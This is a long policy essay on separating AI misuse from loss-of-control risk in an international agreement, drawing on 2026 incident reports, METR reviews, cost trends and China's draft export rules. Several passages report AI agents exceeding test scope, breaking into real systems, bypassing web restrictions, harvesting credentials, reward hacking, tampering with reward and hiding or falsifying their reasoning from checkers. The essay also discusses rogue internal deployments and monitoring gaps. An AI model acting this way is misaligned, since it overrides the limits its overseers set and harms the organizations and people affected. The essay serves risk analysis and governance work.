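Few organizations own hardware on the scale that training requires. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in this data set and China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The largest cluster was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The national shares are approximate because the data set covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's total and Chinese owners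 have reasons not to disclose their clusters.

Sites have grown a good deal since then. In late 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to project that five American sites, built for Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, would each reach about a gigawatt during 2026.

AI developers often rent their chips. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from Microsoft and Oracle, among others. A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer is renting and how heavily they are being used, but usually not what they are computing.

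Only a handful of companies, all in the United States, could therefore train a frontier agent today. Google owns much of its hardware, and the others own or rent theirs. Several Chinese developers can train models some months behind the frontier, using much less computing power. A Chinese state project that pooled the country's chips could probably do more than any one of them. Other governments would have to buy the capacity to train an agent or steal a trained one. Far more groups could *run* such an agent if they had the weights, including most universities, thousands of companies, every sizable intelligence service and some criminals.

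### Loss of control without a release

A dangerous agent may not need to leave the AI company's data centers, although the discussion so far has assumed that it must. The company runs its newest models there, often in great numbers, gives them passwords and code to work on, and pays for the electricity. An agent in that position starts with the capability, hardware, funding and copies, and lacks only freedom from supervision.

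METR calls this danger a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously inside a company without people knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, looking at the agents they use internally. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment.

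METR's evidence suggests that a dangerous agent's motive may be mundane. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train agents to be aggressive about solving problems, or rather about convincing people that they have solved them. On METR's hardest tasks, the agents routinely tried to cheat in ways METR thought humans would not consider. More computing power helps with almost any task, so an agent might take some even if it had no wish to survive or be free.

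A hidden deployment could do lasting harm even if the model's weights were never moved. Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Mythos Preview gives the example of an AI system altering the results of safety research, which would make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily for coding and generating data, while only certain customers had access to it. If a model helps write the code and data used to build its successor, the successor can inherit a fault before anyone has found it. The company could switch everything off, but it would have no reason to until it suspected a problem.

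Anthropic's own records suggest that companies may not notice in time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for anything similar and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of the models was an internal research model never meant for general release, and that all three cases happened in tests run with the security firm Irregular.

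The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and found nothing else as serious. So a capable developer with full records took about seven months to learn that one of its models had broken into somebody's computer. The wider search suggests that such cases are rare, though it relied on one Claude model to judge the transcripts of others.

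In all four cases the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A separate incident at AISI is evidence against blaming the error, because testers there had deliberately switched internet access on. They asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In all these incidents, testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests.

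In a post on its security work, Anthropic attributes the behavior partly to "motivated reasoning", in which a model explains away signs that its surroundings are real, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company suspected that flawed training had encouraged this, so it trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. In simulated scenarios modeled partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

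Another AI model simulated the computers in this experiment, so it measures willingness more than ability. The result still matters for an agreement because it traces one cause of the danger to the training process, where no customer and few inspectors would see it. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the training environments it was using for such problems.

By October, similar problems had appeared outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic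 considered the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the summer's break-ins, which seems right. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The models were bypassing restrictions to finish their tasks, not trying to live on their own.

### How low the risk is, and on whose word

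Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the chance of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning those whose goals or habits conflict with what their developer intended, as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous edition rated it "very low". The most capable model the report covers, called Model 2, was available only inside the company. The report also holds that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from internal use. That ranking is convenient for the argument here and comes from a company with a commercial interest in selling access, so it deserves some caution, although the incidents also support it.

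METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

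A low rating that rests on what models cannot yet do is short-lived, because each stronger model needs a new argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, shows how soon a new one may be needed. Here the reviewers had far more access, and they examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. A treaty inspector would face the same objection, with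 stronger legal backing.

Anthropic's internal supervision has also had gaps. One of the problems the company disclosed, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, was a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a much more alarming account, based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it for the people checking. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

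The sources are anonymous and the story includes no test results, so it is weaker evidence than METR's reviews. "Difficult to contain" could mean anything from a nuisance to an emergency. But neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

One remedy under discussion was to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. This would greatly reduce misuse, since outsiders could no longer direct the models. It would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control, and could increase that risk if the most capable systems ended up working where the fewest outsiders could see them. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded this to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

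Voluntary rules are weak on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility.

### Whether running capacity is the lasting barrier

There is a reasonable argument that the hardware needed to run agents will still limit loss of control after every other barrier has fallen. Capability spreads through release, theft and distillation, and model files are easy to copy. But running the models takes chips, which have limited capacity, need power and are made by few companies. Escaped agents would also face opponents with far more hardware. A thousand agents sharing servers would use less than a thousandth of the chips in a one-gigawatt data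 center, so the people hunting them could use many more agents to do it, assuming those agents followed instructions. If harm on the largest scale requires millions of agents working for months, it also requires a large data center, which can be found and shut down.

The argument is strongest against an agent that has escaped into the wider world. It fails inside a laboratory, where the agent is already in the large data center and detection depends on whether anybody looks. It also depends on how many agents it takes to do something irreversible, which nobody knows. Sixty-four chips would be plenty if a thousand agents and one well-chosen target were enough, and every improvement in chips or model design reduces the number of chips needed.

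Several findings would refute the claim that the need for computing capacity is a barrier to dangerous agents. The clearest would be a controlled trial in which an agent obtained its own servers, paid for them with money it had earned, and kept running for weeks while a competent team tried to remove it. It would be worse if a model small enough for a gaming computer could do all this, because the sellers of data-center chips could no longer help prevent it. Discovering an unauthorized workload that had run for months in a cloud company's data center without the company noticing would also refute the claim. The claim would look stronger if much more capable models kept failing at persistence while their hacking scores rose. AISI and METR could run trials of this kind today in sealed environments, and the parties to an agreement that relies on compute caps ought to ask for the results first.

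## Checking whether the two routes stay separate

Many researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control think loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories. They reason that closed models are ahead of open ones, so any tendency to escape human control will show up first inside a large company. They expect that company to warn others, and developers to then stop publishing weights, or governments to make them stop, before open models catch up. If this is right, an agreement can treat open models only as a misuse risk.

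*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, disputes this. Its author had argued in 2025 that nobody had a plan for preventing loss of control in open models. The author values open-source AI and was not asking for a ban, but thought researchers were counting on a chain of events that probably would not happen.

### The 2025 argument in late 2026

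In the 2025 argument, an alarm might not lead to a halt for four reasons. Companies might keep a serious problem secret. Researchers had no agreed standard for what counts as serious. Other developers would go on publishing weights, and one capable release is enough to put everyone at risk. No government had committed to stopping them.

The researchers were right about where trouble would start. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal research prototype the company never intended to release was the main driver of the summer's break-in.

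The companies were less secretive than the 2025 argument predicted. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had described a separate incident a day earlier, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own within weeks. Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public, which gave the companies some encouragement to disclose.

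The companies were much worse at noticing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool flagged the message board on June 27. The staff on call then decided to let the test continue. OpenAI told the public on July 21, about eight weeks after the first observation. The shortest estimate of open models' lag behind closed ones is 64 days, or about nine weeks. Anthropic took seven months to find its January case, which matches the longest current estimate. Most or all of the warning time can therefore pass before anyone outside the company hears of a problem. The actual warning time may be longer, because the estimates count from when a closed model goes on sale, and OpenAI's prototype never went on sale.

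There is still no agreed standard. The UN's scientific panel held that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said of the same agent, "It's not gone rogue." In his view, it cheated to do what it was asked to do. Both descriptions fit the facts, so two governments could read the same incident report and disagree about whether it should trigger anything.

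The last two reasons have held up completely. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 days after OpenAI's admission, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. No government stopped any of them. Loss of control may well appear first in the laboratories, but there is still no mechanism to keep it there.

### How open models acquire frontier abilities

An open developer can catch up with a closed one. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attacks simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in AISI's test, but AISI compared the two models' skill, and a skilled model isn't necessarily prone to exceed its instructions.

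The tendency may spread too. Axios reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and collected the reward. Any developer who trains agents by rewarding finished tasks can mistakenly reward such exploits, and one with a small staff has fewer people to catch the mistake.

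It also matters who runs the model. A laboratory at least wants to keep control of its systems and can pay for monitoring. The February 2026 essay points out that a great many people will run open models with few precautions or none, and that the safeguards a company develops for its own models will not make those open models safer.

Open models can also become more dangerous after release, because later methods draw more ability out of the same weights. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model answered straight away. Early in 2025, researchers showed that fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked examples could teach such a model to reason at length. Anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could then try this method on it, and Meta had no way to recall those copies.

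DeepSeek's models give a rough idea of how much ability can be left in published weights. The company released V3 in December 2024 and built its reasoning model R1 on the same base. On Epoch AI's general index the original V3 scores 132 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores about 140. A gap of around seven points is similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch puts the training compute of V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴:

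4.0 × 10²⁴ − 3.4 × 10²⁴ = 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 18% more

Excluding failed experiments, the extra work costs a little over $800,000 at the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier for training runs. DeepSeek did this work itself, but V3's weights were public, so another group with the same know-how could have done it without asking DeepSeek.

A test before release therefore finds only the abilities that testers can draw out of a model at the time. Some people conclude that an agreement should judge open models by their training compute, which never changes, rather than by the abilities they currently show. But compute is a poor guide to ability across generations of models. Llama 3.1 405B took more than nine times as much compute to train as R1, yet it scores almost 12 points lower. Defenders of the compute measure could answer that part of this gap is ability nobody has yet drawn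 out of Llama. Nobody can rule that out, which is a reason to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a model is fit to publish.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the third way to catch up. The US science adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable and, according to The Decoder, of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. Neither charge is proven. If both are true, it will be hard to tell how much of the quality of Moonshot's model came from copying and how much from better hardware.

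The filters on closed models do less to prevent the copying of autonomy than the copying of hacking skill. No company blocks ordinary programming or long office tasks, because those are what customers pay for. Someone copying a model can therefore collect thousands of examples of it planning, recovering from errors and continuing to work, which are the skills an agent would need to keep running on its own.

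On the other hand, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. An escaped agent would meet situations that no benchmark covers, so distillation probably shortens the lag more for answering questions than for months of independent work, though nobody has directly measured its effect on such work. Outsiders also can't copy the outputs of a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, which is one benefit of not releasing it.

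### People who cross on purpose

The crossings described so far don't require anyone to intend harm. In April 2023, however, an anonymous developer connected a language model to a simple agent program, called it ChaosGPT, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The stunt did no serious damage, but it showed that somebody was willing to try, using a far weaker model than the ones now free to download.

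Starting an agent and setting it loose is misuse. Once the person who started it can no longer stop it, everyone else faces a loss of control. The usual definition of loss of control refers to the operator's intentions, so a lawyer could argue that ChaosGPT's successor was never out of control because it was doing what its owner wanted. If an agreement assigned the two risks to separate bodies under separate definitions, neither body might be responsible for such a case.

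The victim may not be able to tell the risks apart either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 logged events from a swarm of agents working in short-lived computing environments. When it was published, the company still did not know whether the agents ran on a closed model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one. It reported the incident to law enforcement, as it might have reported a human intruder. Until OpenAI's admission five days later, nobody at Hugging Face could have said whether a treaty's provisions on misuse or on loss of control applied.

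Finally, the routes can cross in the opposite direction, when a government, an employee or a thief misuses an unpublished frontier model. A government with a leading laboratory on its territory may not need to steal the model, and it has data centers to run it. An employee may already have access. A thief would need somewhere to run the weights, but a single eight-chip server is enough for advice or a few intrusions.

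Keeping weights among trusted people has failed before. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week a recipient had leaked the weights for anyone to download. Companies guard their best models more closely now, but according to Axios, OpenAI's own agents still read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Another internal model then found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. These agents did not take any weights, but a spy with a similar agent would have gone after the same credentials.

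So misuse can also come from the big laboratories, where a rule against publishing weights has no effect on it. Good security reduces both this danger and the danger of an agent escaping, but it does less about a government that owns the laboratory. States that cannot get the best models may also make do with weaker ones. The February 2026 essay says that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance.

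### What falling costs change

Even a small group that has a model's weights may not be able to afford to use a dangerous ability in the first months after it appears. How long that lasts depends on how fast the cost falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science exam at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

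Suppose a laboratory has agents in December 2026 that can take over a large company's network and stay hidden, and running them costs $1 million a month. If that cost falls 13-fold each year, the monthly cost after *t* years is $1 million ÷ 13ᵗ.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch's article of February 2026 both give a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. *The Price of Progress* also cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.23-fold fall on another. The slower rates make a large difference within two years.

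| Yearly fall in cost | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $1 million a month | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 10-fold | $1 million a month | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5-fold | $1 million a month | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 3.23-fold | $1 million a month | $310,000 | $96,000 |

If costs fall at the fastest rate, a ransomware gang could afford the agents after a year, and one person with some savings could afford them after two. At the slowest rate, a gang could afford them at the end of 2028, but one person still could not. Users would also need access to the weights. If open models lag by six months, one would have the ability in June 2027, when the agents would cost about $277,000 a month at the 13-fold rate. Until then, only the laboratory, its government and anyone who stole the weights could use it.

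Epoch's trend may not apply to agents like these. Roodman (2026) measured it in *The plunging price of thought*, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In these tests a model answers a question or solves a puzzle, and nobody is trying to find it and shut it down. The rate varied even among these benchmarks, ranging from 7–10-fold a year for game puzzles to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

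Epoch's February article adds that a model below some minimum size is probably too small for strong general agentic ability, however well its developer distills it. If so, the cost of running a dangerous agent can't fall below some minimum, unlike the cost of passing an exam. At the rental price assumed earlier, $5,900 a month rents fewer than two data-center chips. If the smallest capable model needs eight, the two-year figure is too low by a factor of five.

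Prices also include profit. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors arrive. Someone running stolen or downloaded weights pays for chips and electricity but not that premium, so their costs would start lower and fall more slowly.

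The length of the task is a harder obstacle for an agent than the price of each attempt. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Even if each attempt cost 169 times less, 169 times as many attempts for the same money would almost certainly all fail. At 99% a day, the chance of lasting 30 days is about 74%. Better reliability would make such an agent dangerous, but the benchmark-cost trend does not measure reliability. This calculation is too strict because real agents can recover from some errors, though a hunted agent may not always get a second chance.

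The costs of agents may still fall quickly. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* studied tasks somewhat closer to what agents do. Its slowest estimate for one programming benchmark is that costs halve every 2.4 months, a drop of about 30-fold a year. But the benchmark still consists of exercises with answers a computer can check, and the data cover a short period. An agreement should not depend on any one of these rates, and a cautious designer would plan for the fast ones.

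Tabarrok (2026) is more optimistic in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, partly because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This seems right about competition for customers. It is less reassuring about criminals, who choose an open model because no company can watch them use it, although defenders benefit from cheaper models too.

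### Whether stronger systems can contain weaker ones

One reply is that if an open model does produce a rogue agent, better-controlled frontier systems will deal with it. The February 2026 essay quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a leading February 2027 model in 2028. By then, in the scenario, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. It would probably discover any terrorists using the open model to build a bioweapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it didn't.

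For this to work, the lag has to be long relative to the pace of progress. A year's lead is enormous if AI improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. A lead of two to seven months is worth less, though how much less depends on what happens in those months. The unreleased models that employees described to the press in November 2026 may give the laboratories a larger lead than outsiders can see. But the same employees said those models were hard to control, and models that the laboratories can't control are no help for defense.

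The defenders also have to be able to look everywhere. The essay replies to Kokotajlo that this would require something like worldwide, enforced surveillance of people who use open models, within about two years. No single country could impose that on the others, and few AI leaders are willing to argue for it in public. This is a good objection to the idea that defenders could find every bioweapon project early. It is weaker for a hacking agent, which has to access other people's computers to do harm and can be caught there.

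The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence in favor of containment. The company's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and its analysis agents worked through the log in hours instead of days. Hugging Face got the intruders out even though it was using GLM-5.2, a weaker model than the frontier prototype it faced. But by then the intruding agents had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and they were trying to pass a test, not to stay hidden.

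Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on the closed models it tried first blocked its requests. Those safeguards could not distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out. A lead in closed models protects people only if defenders can use those models when they need them, so the companies that make them would have to arrange trusted access in advance. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants "broad access to AI for every defender", which would also give attackers a good deal of access.

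Another reply is that a small rogue fleet would be vastly outnumbered. *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026 mentions an estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents, an upper bound that assumes cheap models. At that number, a rogue fleet of 10,000 would be about one agent in 200,000. The lag matters less in this case, since numbers can make up for a small difference in quality. Falling costs need not change the ratio, because both sides can buy more agents for the same money.

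Outnumbering attackers helps defenders when attack and defense are roughly balanced and both sides compete for the same things, such as money, computers or control of a network. It helps much less when the attacker needs to succeed only once. If 100 agents can design a pathogen in a month, it doesn't matter that a billion others are doing unrelated work. Falling costs then favor the attacker, who has to do a fixed amount of work only once, while the defenders have to protect everybody. Containment is therefore a reasonable hope against hacking and fraud but is unlikely to work against biological weapons.

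### Sorting capabilities by date

Abilities move from one route to the other, so anyone designing an agreement has to sort them by date. Three dates matter for any dangerous ability: when a frontier system first has it, including systems that nobody outside the company has seen; when somebody can get it out of published weights; and when a small group can afford to run it long enough to do harm. Until the second date, the only people to worry about are the laboratories, their governments, insiders and thieves. Once the second and third dates have both passed, small actors have the ability too.

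It then remains to ask whether the harm needs a person to keep directing the system. If it does, the ability belongs with misuse. If an agent could also do the harm on its own initiative, the ability belongs with both risks, whatever its first user had in mind. By the evidence of December 2026, four examples come out like this:

| Ability | In published weights? | Affordable for a small group? | Where it belongs |
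|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice on a biological weapon | Yes, though its value to a novice is uncertain | Yes, for a few dollars | Misuse |
| Attacking a weakly defended company network | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Surviving for weeks on its own servers while people hunt it | Not shown | Yes, if one server is enough | Loss of control for now, and both once open models can do it |
| Secretly altering safety research inside a laboratory | Makes little difference, since the agent must already work there | No | Loss of control, and misuse by insiders |

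The third row needs the most attention. Suppose a laboratory's internal model first has this ability in January 2027. At the current lag of two to seven months, a model with published weights would have it between March and August, or somewhat later if the laboratory keeps its own model to itself. One server costs about $29,000 a month, so price would hardly delay the crossing. If the laboratory took eight weeks to notice and report the problem, as OpenAI did, the report could come out in the same month that the weights became available to download. The sorting therefore has to use forecast dates, with the short end of the lag for any ability that could do irreversible harm. Testers also have to repeat it on models already published whenever somebody finds a better way to train or run them.

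## Choosing obligations against misuse

An AI ability classed as a misuse risk is either already available in models with published weights or likely to be within months. An agreement against misuse therefore needs some obligations that apply before weights are published and others that still work afterward.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures against misuse by where they act on the path to harm. The path has five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps change which AI exists or who can get it. The paper calls measures at the later steps "adaptation", because they change the rest of society to reduce the damage from AI that is already available. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance),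 make it less likely to succeed (defense), or limit the damage when it does succeed (remedy). Suppose a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can keep staff contact details private, train people to recognize the emails, and leave some false documents on its servers so that buyers cannot trust any documents the criminal steals and tries to sell.

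The main obligations appear below in the order in which they act.

| Obligation | Who carries it out | How to check | What still works once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | The developer | Search the training data and question the model | The gap in the model's knowledge, until a user fills it |
| Testing before release | The developer and a government tester | Compare the tested file with the published one | The warning to defenders |
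| Delayed or tiered release | The developer | Watch for the weights | Nothing |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Upload a forbidden model as a trial | Removal of the copies that are easiest to find |
| Duties on cloud companies | Anyone who rents out data-center chips | Try to rent chips under a false name | Customer records, for models too big for a home computer |
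| Screening DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Place trial orders | All of it |
| Criminal law | Police and courts | Read the laws and count unanswered requests for help | All of it, if the police can find the culprit |
| Defense | Software makers, hospitals, utilities and health agencies | Inspect systems and hold drills | All of it |

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the developer never trained the model on the dangerous material, a user has to find that material and train the model on it. A related method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose a body of knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues count it among the safeguards that are harder to undo.

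To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. AISI later tested the published model and found it was still strong at cyberattacks.

Removing knowledge from a model is a poor defense against hacking because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a bug has most of what it needs to exploit one, and customers pay for the repairs. The literature on making pathogens more dangerous is much smaller, and few customers need it. Still, Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model without virology is less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. An agreement could reasonably require developers to remove a short list of biological topics.

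Compliance would be hard to check. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, so an inspector would have to examine the developer's filter, search the data for listed documents and question the finished model about them. The list would have to stay secret, because it would show weapon-makers which documents to look for. A group with the model's weights, the excluded documents and some skill at fine-tuning could also try to restore the knowledge.

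### Testing and delaying a release

Before release, the developer gives the finished weights to a government institute or government-approved laboratory for testing. The tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. Anyone who later downloads the model can easily check whether it is the version that passed by computing the hash again.

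Judging the model is harder. Testers have to act like attackers by removing the model's refusals, fine-tuning it and giving it good tools, because some users will do the same within days. Developers don't always know what their models can do, either. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills had improved faster than expected during the last phase of training. In Anthropic's tests, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit software flaws, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview.

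Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. Two weeks is enough time to run tests but not to repair much software. A longer tiered release would give the model first to vetted defenders, then to customers of a service the developer can monitor, and finally to everyone as a download. The developer would carry out the release, and anyone could see whether it published the weights early.

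It is hard to decide when the wait should end. A fixed period is easy to enforce but may run out before the organizations most at risk have updated their systems. A wait that lasts until defenders are ready could last forever, because some never will be. One compromise is a fixed period that a government may extend once if it publishes its evidence for the extension.

A three-month wait would lengthen the present lag of four to seven months to between seven and ten months, provided that no developer outside the agreement published an equally capable model first. The burden would fall on open developers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that the attention Chinese start-ups get from publishing their weights helps them find investors and staff. Publishing also lets other people's hardware do some of the serving, which helps because chips are scarce and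 the start-ups struggle to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. A wait could therefore hurt Moonshot or Z.ai badly, while Anthropic would hardly notice it.

### China's draft export catalogue

Since the leading open models are Chinese, any rule on releasing them depends heavily on what Beijing is willing to enforce. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies there from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

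On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue that governs technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40, including AI-driven generation of malicious code, and require a license to export the other 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

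Whether the restrictions apply to any item on the restricted list depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. A commerce ministry spokesperson went through the cases in answers to reporters, published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection for other companies' software), a website, an app or a software service | Not an export of the model |
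| As a light version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Installed on servers abroad | An export that needs a license |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export that can get an automatic license |
| Published as open weights | An export that can get an automatic license |
| Already public, through open release or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |

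The spokesperson said that with an automatic license, a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. So the draft would change little for published weights, beyond requiring developers to notify the government first. Every Chinese model already available for download would stay available.

One possible exception is a general model that is good enough at hacking to write malicious code. The draft does not make clear whether the ministries would treat such a model as a prohibited technology. If they did, an automatic license would presumably not help, and the prohibition could stop releases like that of GLM-5.3. If they applied the prohibition only to purpose-built attack tools, it would hardly affect open models.

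Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and by early December there were no reports that the ministries had adopted it. But a temporary rule has been in force since October 16 and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. The rule, whose text appears in 新京报's *两部门就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见* (2026), requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

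DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. MiniMax's registration covers open release and licensing abroad for some recent models and some not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). A filing that covers several models in advance is a poor substitute for testing each one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, when the temporary rule was already in force.

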